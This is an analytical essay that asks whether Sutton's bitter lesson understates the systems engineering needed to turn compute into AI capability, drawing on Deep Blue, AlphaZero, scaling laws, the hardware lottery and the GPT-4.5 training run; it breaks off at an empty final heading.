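# Does the Bitter Lesson Understate the Engineering Needed to Turn Compute into AI Capability?

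## What the bitter lesson says about computation and human effort

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the domain in the long run. Richard Sutton made this claim in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. Many people have since read the essay as a case for training ever larger models on ever more chips.

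Critics can accept much of Sutton's history and still think his account is incomplete. Chips alone are not enough, because engineers have to split one calculation across thousands of them, keep it running for weeks and track down faults that appear only at that scale. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that AI's successes had taken a good deal more human ingenuity than Sutton allowed for. If Brooks was right and that ingenuity is scarce, forecasts based only on the number of chips may overestimate the pace of AI progress.

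### Training runs, FLOP and scaling laws

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are huge collections of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into a prediction. A training run sets these numbers. The training program feeds the network a batch of examples, which for a language model are usually pieces of text split into fragments called tokens. It measures the error in the network's predictions, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced that error, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Pre-training, the first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The chips work in parallel, each handling part of the data or part of the network, and they have to keep exchanging results because every step starts from numbers that all of them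 helped to compute.

Researchers measure compute, the amount of calculation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives 6 × parameters × training tokens as a rule of thumb for the compute used to train an ordinary language model. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the rule to Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

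*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller run, in which a language model of the same name was pre-trained on up to 512 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI chip) for about 23 days. The run used about 235,000 GPU-hours and 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the GPUs averaged 21% of their rated peak speed. A single GPU working at the same speed would have taken about 27 years.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many runs, for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data and compute grow. Lu's compact version is error ≈ E + K × C^(−κ), where C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and K and κ are fitted constants. The exponent κ is small. In Lu's worked example it is 0.063, so ten times the compute removes about 14% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes roughly 60,000 times the compute. These returns are poor but predictable,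 which helps explain why companies will pay for the next run before they have seen the model.

The formula takes C, the amount of compute, as given. Lu points out that the classical laws leave out how long the compute takes to supply, how much power it draws and how much systems engineering it needs. Systems engineering here means the work on chips, networks, numerical code and training software that makes training at a given scale possible. Lu proposes reading C as "logical compute", the work that the model implies on paper, and dividing it by a separate efficiency term to get the energy actually used. Chip design, number formats, network architecture and systems software all affect that term. Two laboratories can therefore reach the same point on the curve using very different amounts of energy.

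### The argument and its cases

Sutton starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This trend is a broader version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over the few years of a research project, however, the available computation looks roughly constant, so a researcher who wants a better program soon sensibly builds in what people know about the problem. Sutton grants that this "always helps in the short term". But programs full of human knowledge eventually plateau, and the knowledge complicates them in ways that make extra computation harder to use. As computation gets cheaper, they fall behind programs that use search (trying many possibilities and keeping the best) or learning (adjusting the program from data or experience). Sutton thinks these are the two methods that seem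 to keep improving however much computation they get.

Sutton gives four cases, starting with chess, which needs a closer look below. Go followed 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human understanding of the game so that programs could search less, and Sutton judges that all of it proved irrelevant or worse once programs combined large-scale search with learning from self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows how little human knowledge of the game a program could need. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the program received only the board position, without even the beginner's rule against filling in one's own eyes (the enclosed points that keep a group of stones alive). It played 25,000 games against itself in each round of training, with 1,600 simulations for every move.

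In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some programs used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, while others used statistical methods that did much more computation. The statistical programs won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. Rogers (2026), in slides on the lesson's place in language research, repeats Frederick Jelinek's well-known joke that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. In computer vision, hand-designed detectors for edges and other features similarly gave way to neural networks that build in only convolution (applying the same small filter at every position in an image) and a few invariances.

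Sutton chose these cases, and some others don't fit the lesson. Michael Nielsen, a science writer who describes himself as an interested non-expert, mentions integer factorisation, where mathematical insight has contributed far more than faster chips. He also objects that "ultimately", a key word in Sutton's thesis, could mean five years or a hundred. Sutton has since limited the claim. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of September 2025, how the lesson would fare after human-level AI arrives, Sutton called it an "empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years. He was also unsure whether large language models are a case of it, since they use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge.

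Falling prices explain only part of the recent growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, and training costs have risen 3.5 times a year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 5.2 times a year (1.49 × 3.5), close to the fivefold estimate. The periods differ, so any split is rough, but on a logarithmic scale about a quarter of the growth comes from cheaper computation and the rest from higher spending, much of it on extra chips running in parallel. This matters for the engineering question because a faster chip runs an existing program faster with little further work, whereas engineers have to make a thousand additional chips work together.

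### Deep Blue in numbers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Sutton credits the win to "a simpler, search-based approach with special hardware and software". That hardware and software took more than a decade of work.

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) traces Deep Blue back to ChipTest, a 1986 machine that searched about 500,000 positions a second with one custom chip for generating moves. IBM later spent three years on a new chip that was a complete chess machine in itself, lost to Kasparov with it in 1996, and revised it heavily for the 1997 rematch. The rematch machine had 480 of the revised chips, attached to 30 processors of a supercomputer. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions per position. In a typical search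 of 12 plies (a ply is one player's move), one processor handled the first four, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips handled the rest.

Deep Blue could in theory search about a billion positions a second, but in play it sustained 200 million. Hsu estimates that more software work could have made it two to four times faster, but the team chose to put the effort into chess knowledge. Deep Blue was still about 400 times faster than ChipTest had been a decade earlier. Only a factor of four or five came from the individual chip. Nearly all the rest came from running hundreds of chips at once, even with four fifths of their combined peak speed lost. Faults could reduce speed just as much. Early in 1997, a hardware bug and a reduced clock speed held a test chip to between 7% and 14% of its regular speed.

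That crippled chip still won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs. It was searching no faster than the best commercial program on an ordinary PC, so speed can't explain the result. The most likely explanation is the chess knowledge on the chip. After the 1996 defeat, Hsu's team had decided that knowledge came first and speed second, because speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". Nielsen estimates that Deep Blue used roughly 8,000 features to evaluate a position, down to the value of a rook behind a pawn that may be about to capture, and he calls the machine a hybrid of domain knowledge and massive search. His description fits Hsu's account better than Sutton's summary does. Sutton's long-run claim still holds, since DeepMind's AlphaZero later taught itself chess from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach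 would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

### Three kinds of human effort

The people who built Deep Blue put in three kinds of work. They supplied knowledge of chess, such as what a rook on an open file is worth. They relied on general methods that earlier researchers had designed, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move and works for many two-player games. Hsu calculates that at Deep Blue's roughly 40 billion positions per move, alpha-beta pruning multiplied the search speed by up to 40 billion, provided the program looked at good moves first. They also did systems engineering, which included building the chips, layering the search across 30 processors, and hunting for the bug.

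Sutton argues against relying on domain knowledge and in favour of designing general methods. He wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves, and inventing those takes highly skilled human work. He says almost nothing about systems engineering. He mentions the "special hardware and software" used in computer chess in 1997, and remarks that Go knowledge lost its value once search "was applied effectively at scale". On speech, he writes that building in human knowledge proved a waste of researchers' time once computation grew plentiful and "a means was found" to use it well, but he doesn't say who found it. He doesn't mention hardware or software in the passage on vision.

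*TinyTorch* (2026), which presents a course in building machine-learning software, derives a "systems imperative" from Sutton's essay and attributes every breakthrough to computational efficiency. The phrase isn't Sutton's, and the emphasis suits a course that trains systems engineers. A plainer reading is that Sutton expected the computation to arrive, since he writes that more of it "inevitably becomes available". He focuses on which methods can use it.

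Yet systems that used less domain knowledge did not need less engineering, even in the games that best support Sutton's case. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the AlphaZero paper, reports using 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks) to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks over 700,000 steps. AlphaZero needed no advice from grandmasters, but it did need special hardware and software, on a larger scale than Deep Blue had.

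The kinds of work overlap. Deep Blue's chips had chess knowledge built into their circuits, and convolution both encodes an assumption about images and saves arithmetic. But code that keeps 5,000 chips busy contains no chess knowledge, so Sutton's argument against domain knowledge doesn't apply to it.

Systems engineering may still share a weakness with domain knowledge. Patel suggested to Sutton that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than compute, which grows exponentially, and Sutton agreed. Engineers' work is also skilled human labour, so it matters whether systems engineering is a separate input that can run short while chips are plentiful, or part of what scaling up has always involved. Engineering could be indispensable and still not change a forecast if it has always kept pace with compute, because past trends would already include its effects. The forecast would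 have to change if engineers began to fall behind compute, or if AI systems took over their work and did it faster.

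## The view that engineering is part of scaling

Defenders of the bitter lesson can accept the whole Deep Blue story and still deny that it counts against Sutton. In their view, the people who get thousands of chips to work on one calculation are following the lesson, because they are putting more computation to use. If so, engineering is part of scaling, and a forecaster can count chips and assume that the engineers needed to use them will be available.

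This view is more modest than the slogan "scale is all you need". *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient model design, traces that slogan to Sutton's essay, or to a misreading of it, and argues that scale is necessary but can't explain recent progress by itself. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an ICLR blog post, separates a "soft" reading of Sutton, limited to his historical claim, from the "hard" reading that scale is all you need. It expresses doubt that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading. People who treat engineering as part of scaling need only the soft reading.

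### What Sutton has said since 2019

Sutton doesn't hold the hard reading either. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, he summed up the essay and added, "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation." When a host suggested that the contrast was with algorithms that scale with data, Sutton said it was with human input.

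That correction helps with the question of engineering but doesn't settle it. Sutton's test is whether a method improves with more machines or only with more people. Training software passes if the finished code can use more machines, but the work of writing it may not, because that takes people.

He has also become more definite about large language models. In 2025 he told Patel that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, and that this would be another instance of the lesson. By the time of the Sequoia episode, he considered language models both a positive and a negative example of it. In his view, they allowed an enormous increase in computation by absorbing the internet, but the internet is finite, and dependence on human text eventually holds them back. The laboratories use synthetic data (training examples that a program generates) to get past that limit, but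 he called such data "a big mistake". His co-founder Khurram Javed explained that people still have to judge which synthetic data is good, and asked who would produce it if all the laboratories' engineers went on vacation.

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build an agent that keeps learning as it runs and uses about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. The same month, he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). Sutton would have little reason to start such a company if he thought more chips would be enough.

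Sutton now also gives researchers a good deal of credit. He told Patel that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, will find a solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in it makes that solution work well on new problems. When networks do generalise well, he said, "the researchers did it", by fiddling until they found something that worked. That fiddling is skilled human work, and much of it concerns the network rather than any particular task.

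### Work that adds no knowledge of the task

The simplest argument for counting engineering as part of scaling is that systems work adds no knowledge of the task, so Sutton's warning doesn't apply to it. AlphaZero's code illustrated this, because the same code can be used to train a program to play chess or shogi.

This view successfully defends engineers against Sutton's criticism, but it doesn't show that his account explains what they contribute. Similarly, a historian of aviation could criticise flapping wings without objecting to metallurgy, and still not explain how engines were developed.

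The line between neutral work and task knowledge is also harder to draw for language models than for games. The ICLR Blogposts essay points out that a program can generate games of Go for free, whereas someone has to write text. It gives the example of "data ablation", in which developers choose training data to raise scores on benchmarks they picked beforehand, and compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of language rules by hand. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes Beren Millidge, who likewise sees the billions that laboratories pay experts for questions and worked answers as a return to expert systems, earlier programs that ran on specialists' hand-coded rules.

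Sutton would probably agree with much of this, given his doubts about language models. The argument therefore counts keeping a cluster running as part of scaling, but not commissioning chemistry questions. A laboratory needs both kinds of work, and may spend a bigger "scaling" budget on either.

### Removing the obstacles to more compute

A bolder argument holds that engineers help put the lesson into practice, because a method can't benefit from computation it can't use. In an October 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel read the lesson as advice to find the techniques that use compute most effectively and scalably. On that reading, people earn credit for making additional FLOP useful rather than for simply using more.

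Defenders on AI forums add that a technique that beats the established one with less compute is consistent with the lesson, as long as it does even better with more. They point to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Other developers quickly copied the technique, and the companies with the most compute were best placed to profit from it. A very large data centre takes a year or two to build, so these companies have time to adopt a new technique before its inventor can match their hardware.

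Lu's formula makes the condition more exact. Suppose better engineering lets the same chips do m times as much useful calculation. Then mC takes the place of C, and the model's error becomes

error ≈ E + K × (mC)^(−κ).

With Lu's example value of κ = 0.063, doubling the useful work (m = 2) removes about 4% of the error above the floor, whatever the size of the run. In Sutton's history, hand-built knowledge lowers the error at first but leaves the program with a higher floor or a smaller exponent, so a general method overtakes it once C is large enough. The forum argument is right that these are different kinds of improvement and that only hand-built knowledge fits Sutton's warning.

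The formula also implies a limit on how much engineers can gain by keeping chips busier. The GPUs that trained EngGPT2 averaged 21% of their peak speed, so running them at full speed would have increased their output less than fivefold. Once the chips are fully busy, engineers have to find more efficient ways of doing the arithmetic or make larger clusters work. Each improvement can be made only once, so a defender of this view has to assume that engineers will keep finding new ones.

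An example from chess seems to count against the argument. Leela, a program that taught itself chess from the rules, was a model example of the lesson. Its rival Stockfish combined a very fast search with hand-written rules for evaluating positions. According to the blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Stockfish's team then adopted Leela's deep-learning techniques, trained a network hundreds of times smaller than the top Leela network, added it to their own search and "crushed Leela overnight". Stockfish has been the top program since 2020 and can run on a phone. The post concludes that the team "utterly rejected scaling laws".

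That conclusion goes too far. A small network takes less time to judge a position, so the same processor can look further ahead, and search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. Stockfish also gets stronger with more computing time. The case refutes the idea that the bigger network always wins, but Sutton never claimed that. It also shows that engineering matters, since both programs used search and learning, and the one that made better use of its hardware won with the smaller model. The view that engineering is part of scaling fits this result so easily that the view may be hard to disprove.

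### Engineers hired with the chip money

Another argument is that anyone who can afford the chips can also afford to hire people to run them, and has a strong reason to do so. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on chips, and its engineers find a way to get 10% more useful work from each one. That saves the company from buying another $1 billion of chips, which is enough to pay a thousand engineers a million dollars each. Owners of more expensive clusters will therefore pay more to keep them from sitting idle.

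*Bitter Economics* (Casado, 2025) makes a stronger claim about the relation between money and results. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, starts from the observation that money rarely speeds up ordinary software development. Large projects take years and thousands of people, and adding staff often makes things worse, as Fred Brooks (not the roboticist Rodney Brooks) argued in *The Mythical Man-Month*. Casado thinks AI is different because relatively small teams with plenty of data and GPUs can build very powerful systems, and the systems improve as more money goes in. He concludes that a broad class of technical problems becomes "simply a matter of economics", and he calls this an "almost tautological" result of Sutton's observation.

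Casado's firm invests in companies, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He also gives no figures for what AI companies spend on engineers and on chips. A larger problem is that his argument doesn't quite support this view. He tells companies to prefer brute-force compute to both clever engineering and clever algorithms, while Sutton's essay never treats compute and engineering as alternatives. Casado then remarks that the industry has become so good at scaling AI with GPUs that electrical power is now the main limit, but it was engineers who developed that ability.

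Casado's point about ordinary software can also be used against him. If the code that runs a training cluster behaves like other large software projects, doubling spending on engineers won't double their progress, and a company could double its chip order and find that its engineers can't keep up. Casado answers that AI teams can stay small, but that holds only if clusters don't become much harder to run as they grow. He allows that they might, since he expects the good times to last "until we hit the next wall of complexity".

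He also notes that the fastest-growing AI companies are hiring software engineers as fast as they can. This could mean that companies can buy the engineering they need, or that engineers are in short supply. Higher budgets raise salaries immediately, but engineers take longer to gain experience keeping very large training runs going. The argument from money is a good reason to expect spending on engineers to follow spending on chips. How much engineering the money buys depends on how fast the skilled workforce grows and whether AI systems can do the work.

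### Gains that carry over to the next run

Sutton argues that domain knowledge eventually stops improving a system and then hinders further progress. Defenders of engineering reply that the gains from engineering accumulate. A team that has worked out how to split a network across thousands of chips can reuse the method on the next network, and so can its competitors once they learn of it.

The history of games offers some support for this view. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program, with an additional innovation in how the search worked. TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects an earlier prediction based on a later one. Learning from play was still useful on a far larger machine and in a much harder game.

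Deep Blue shows that later systems can't always reuse earlier engineering. Alpha-beta pruning was useful in other programs before and after Deep Blue, but its chess chips were of no use to AlphaZero, which ran on TPUs. Engineering seems to last longer when it is less closely tied to one task or machine. Most of the work on a modern training cluster probably falls between these cases. A method for dividing up the calculation can outlast several generations of chips, but the code that implements it needs revision for each. Larger clusters also bring new faults that earlier solutions don't fully cover.

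Sutton's own plans are a bigger problem for this argument. He told Sequoia Capital that people will eventually copy an agent and let it go on learning, instead of spending vast sums to retrain models from the internet. If he is right, much of the engineering behind giant training runs will lose its value, as hand-written chess judgements did, even though this engineering contains no domain knowledge. Its gains carry over for as long as developers train models in roughly the present way. That may be a long time, and is long enough to matter for forecasts over the next few years, but this claim is weaker than the one Sutton makes for search and learning.

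### Whether the thesis can fail

These arguments defend the lesson by broadening it, and the most serious objection to the view is that no result could then count against it. If a bigger cluster produces a better model, defenders can credit computation. If it produces a worse one, they can say that engineers haven't yet learned how to use the cluster. If a smaller system wins through better engineering, as Stockfish did, they can say that it "leveraged" its computation more effectively. Casado meant "almost tautological" as praise, but forecasters have reason to worry about it, because a tautology can't be used to predict anything.

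The lack of a deadline, which Nielsen complained about, makes this worse. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) sums up the lesson as the claim that scale "will eventually work". In a blog post, Li goes further and proposes that the real lesson is "there's always another axis to scale". In Li's account, developers ran short of data for pre-training and turned to reinforcement learning, then to letting models search for longer when in use, then to teams of models. That may be a reasonable history, but no failure could refute it as a rule for the future, because one can always say that the next axis is coming.

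Sutton's remarks on language models have a similar problem, because the models' success supports the lesson and their replacement would too. His prediction that systems that learn from experience will overtake models built on human text could still turn out false, but he hasn't said when he expects this to happen.

One reply is that the lesson is advice about how to spend a research career, and advice only has to be useful. That is a fair reading of the 2019 essay, though Sutton also makes a historical claim that can be tested against counterexamples. But this reply doesn't help anyone who wants to forecast AI capability from the number of chips, because a forecast needs a claim that could be wrong. The best reply is to state in advance what evidence would refute the thesis.

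People who think engineering is part of scaling make a distinctive claim, that developers with the money to scale will also get the engineering. Comparing developers who have similar hardware and can all afford to hire engineers would test this better than the experiment suggested by Javed's question about the vacation, in which the engineers are sent home and ten times as many chips are added. People who hold this view would expect that run to fail, so its failure wouldn't refute them.

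The test would count each developer's compute as the number of chips, times their rated peak speed, times the length of the run, including any time lost to failures. Engineers' work could not raise this figure. If the test counted only useful calculation, the figure would already include the engineers' success, and engineering would seem to make no difference. Each developer would report its model's prediction error on the same unseen text straight after pre-training, before the model is trained on most of the expert-written questions and answers. The error would be measured per byte, because models divide text into tokens differently. A scaling law would then convert the differences in error into differences in compute.

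If this view is right, gaps between developers should be small. Its defenders could agree, for example, that developers with two years' experience and ample money should come within a factor of two of one another, and that a tenfold gap lasting another two years would refute the view. A gap between twofold and tenfold would not settle the question. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a factor of two is about five months of growth and a factor of ten is about 17 months. Other thresholds might work as well, provided that everyone agreed on them before seeing the results.

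The test would need precise measurements, because with an exponent as small as Lu's, a twofold gap in compute changes the error above the floor by only about 4%. Developers also differ in their data and network designs, so a gap in error would reflect these as well as systems engineering unless they reported how busy their chips were and how much time they lost. The leading companies keep most of this secret. Developers who publish their chip counts, GPU-hours and speeds, as EngGPT2's did, could run a first version of the test among themselves.

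## The view that engineering is a separate and scarce input

Other people think a developer can have plenty of chips but too little of the skilled engineering that makes them useful.

### Brooks on the total cost of a solution

In *A Better Lesson*, his 2019 reply to Sutton, Rodney Brooks argued that deep learning had changed where human ingenuity was needed but had not removed the need for it. Programmers no longer wrote rules for recognising a cat, but somebody still had to design the network, choose how to train it and label the pictures. He called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out, and wanted researchers to count everything that goes into a solution, including energy and human ingenuity.

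Several of his six points now look wrong. He wrote that most problems needed their own network design, but developers now use one design, the transformer, for text, images, sound and much else. He expected special-purpose chips for running trained networks to be tied to particular solutions, so that every new problem would need new hardware, but the same GPUs now run models for all these tasks. He also thought that the rising cost of training was unsustainable and that Moore's law was slowing, but Epoch AI's figures show that training spending and chip performance per dollar are both still rising fast.

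Brooks was more accurate about electricity and about who would be able to take part. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. Sutton's 20-watt target for his new agent matches the figure Brooks had used when he complained about how much power AI uses. The open research project Marin began training a 535-billion-parameter model in September 2026, relying on GPU time donated by the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

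Only his points about network design, power and chips concern engineering. But counting the total effort doesn't always support his side. Suppose 50 teams of 20 people each build a program for one language task, and then a single team of 500 trains a model that can do all 50 tasks. The single team has a harder job, but the total number of people falls from 1,000 to 500. Human effort per task can therefore fall while effort per system rises. Sutton's history is mostly about effort per task, but a forecaster who wants to know whether next year's cluster will work needs to consider effort per system.

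### The hardware lottery

Chips can also affect which ideas researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the components of modern neural networks by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the method for working out how each parameter should change. But training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the ordinary processors (CPUs) of the time spent too long moving those numbers to and from memory. In the 2000s, researchers began using GPUs, chips developed for video games that can do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task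 with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which were good for writing logical rules but cumbersome for writing neural networks.

Sutton treats the ability to exploit computation as a property of a method, but Hooker's history suggests that it also depends on the machine. A researcher comparing neural networks with rule-based programs in 1985, with the computers and programming languages then available, might well have concluded that the networks were the ones that didn't scale.

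Sutton could fairly reply that he only claimed general methods would win in the long run, and neural networks did. Nobody designed the GPU for neural networks either, so they benefited more from luck than from deliberate engineering. Still, Hooker puts the delay at about three decades, which is long enough to make most forecasts wrong.

She expected specialised chips to make the problem worse. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to better handle objects seen from different angles, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which chip designers had tuned for multiplying matrices. A new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so few companies would build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) makes the same argument about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing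 it one token at a time.

Hooker concedes that nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks may also not be very good. Her examples still show that the value of a given amount of compute depends on earlier engineering choices, but not that engineering is scarce today, since a developer who sticks with transformers benefits from the tuning others have already done.

### Five conditions for scaling

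Even with transformers, adding compute often fails to improve the model. In August 2026, a researcher who trains language models listed five things a developer has to get right before more compute reliably helps: the training objective, the data, the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and the infrastructure. Getting any one of them wrong can ruin the training run.

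The training objective has to leave a larger model with more to learn. Predicting the next token does this very well because text always contains more to predict. A network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, however, may get nearly all of them right by learning a few telltale features, so a bigger network has little to gain.

Training data can be so simple that the model soon learns everything in it, or so random that there is nothing to learn. It can also lead the model to learn the wrong things. A model trained on an ordinary sample of the web will learn forum slang and celebrity gossip long before it masters advanced mathematics, which is rare there. Making the model bigger so that it learns the mathematics is expensive, and developers do better to add more mathematics to the data.

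The architecture has to be able to represent the patterns in the data, and it also has to keep signals from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the network's layers. If each of 100 layers makes a signal 10% larger, it grows nearly 14,000-fold (1.1¹⁰⁰), and if each makes it 10% smaller, only about one part in 38,000 is left (0.9¹⁰⁰). The corrections that training sends back through the layers can explode or vanish in the same way. Researchers needed several inventions to prevent this, including residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, and normalisation, which rescales it.

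The optimiser has to keep making progress for the whole training run. Plain gradient descent generally does badly on large language models, so developers turned to variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. They also have to set the overall step size, or learning rate. Trying dozens of values at full scale would take too much compute, so they try them on small models and use theory to work out the right setting for the large one.

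The researcher thinks infrastructure, which is mostly systems engineering, is now often the hardest condition to meet, because the field has already done most of the research on the other four. This judgement rests on experience, not measurements, and applies mainly to pre-training. Reinforcement learning is less well understood and has no agreed public scaling laws yet.

A large model that meets these conditions poorly can lose to a small one that meets them well. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports an example from a later essay by Hooker, in which the language model Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. The example is weaker evidence against compute than it looks, because a small model can make up some of the difference by training on more text.

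On this account, scaling works reliably only under certain conditions, which developers have to achieve and then maintain. When the conditions are met, the error falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute. Making a model bigger without them usually disappoints, which would explain why the field took so long to discover scaling when anyone could have tried it. The conditions also get harder to meet as runs grow, so a developer who has met them before can fail to meet them later. A scaling law fitted only to successful runs doesn't capture that risk. Lu's formula gives the expected error of a successful run of size C, but not the chance that the run will succeed.

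Marin's run offers a public check because Open Athena predicted in advance how the model would score on a standard benchmark at the end of pre-training, which it expected on 1 December 2026. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters per token and trains on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. A score close to the prediction would suggest that the run stayed in the regime, and a large miss would suggest a problem as training was scaled up.

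The researcher doesn't reject the bitter lesson. He thinks it favours whatever removes the bottlenecks, because people can then use a growing supply of compute. That is very close to the view that engineering is part of scaling. The remaining dispute is whether engineers will remove each new bottleneck as fast as the chips arrive.

### Bugs that appear only at scale

Small trial runs don't reveal every problem in advance, because some bugs do almost no harm in a small model but ruin a large one. The researcher's main example is a leak of future tokens. During training, the model has to predict each token from the ones before it, but the program processes a whole passage at once to save time, so the code has to hide all the later tokens.

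A leak can arise in a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts (experts) of which only a few work on each token. In one version, each expert scores every token in the passage and takes the highest-scoring ones. Suppose the passage has eight tokens and an expert takes two. If it rejects the third token, at least two other tokens scored higher, and these may come later in the passage. The rejection can therefore give the network information about text it should not have access to.

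The clue carries at most one bit of information, since it comes from a single yes-or-no choice. A small model can't use it, so its results look normal, but a large model can. Suppose the large model's error above the floor is 0.5 bits per token. In Lu's example, ten times the compute removes about 14% of that, or 0.07 bits. A leak that provides only 0.1 bits per token would therefore lower the training error more than a tenfold increase in compute would. Training pushes the model to exploit the leak instead of learning the language. When the finished model writes its own text, there are no later tokens to provide clues, and its predictions become much less accurate.

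An engineer can find such a leak in a small model by changing a later token and checking whether any earlier prediction changes. But someone has to think of running this test, because the small model's scores don't reveal the leak and the large model's training error looks better than expected.

Other bugs are too rare to show up in a small trial run. Suppose a fault crashes a run on 50,000 GPUs once every 1,000 steps, and each GPU is equally likely to cause it. On 500 GPUs, the fault would appear about once every 100,000 steps, and most trial runs would end before it appeared.

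### The GPT-4.5 run

OpenAI had to deal with a rare bug while training GPT-4.5, a very large language model released in February 2025. Members of the team discussed the run in a recorded conversation that spring. Deciphr AI's machine-made summary, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, quotes them as saying that the project had begun about two years earlier and had taken hundreds of people, "almost all of OpenAI's effort". They prepared for a year but still began training with unsolved problems. Hardware failures were common at first because the machines were new, but became much rarer as the engineers got to know the machines.

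In remarks collected in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several and change the software it had used for GPT-4. The run also kept crashing, once every 100 to 1,000 steps, which he described as very easy to dismiss.

The engineers had several open bugs with apparently unrelated symptoms, and they voted on the most likely cause. The correct answer received the fewest votes. It was a bug in the sum function of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, and it affected a code path that most users never reach. Fixing it resolved all the symptoms. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the consequences as silent errors, meaning that calculations could be wrong without warning.

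The run's schedule is the best evidence that engineering was a separate input. Tootoonchian recalled that the team's status tracker once showed an estimate of about two years of training, which then fell to something "tangible". Lockwood attributes the change to improvements the engineers made during the run. Someone who knew only how many chips OpenAI had could not have told whether training would take two years or far less.

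All this work still produced a model that many people found disappointing. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported at the model's launch that it already lagged behind competitors. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. The team, by contrast, said that users had liked the model more than expected. But GPT-4.5 cost developers 15 times as much per input token as OpenAI's mainstream model, GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token, and OpenAI stopped offering it to them that July.

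Once OpenAI's engineers had the infrastructure working, the team ran short of data. Its members said GPT-4.5 was the first model for which data, in some respects, limited them more than compute. Critics who want forecasters to count engineering should therefore want them to count data too.

The team's remarks also count against the idea that engineering stays scarce. According to Weights & Biases, the improved system would let OpenAI retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. Skilled labour was much scarcer at the largest scale the company had tried than at the next scale down.

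### Whether AI still needs giant clusters

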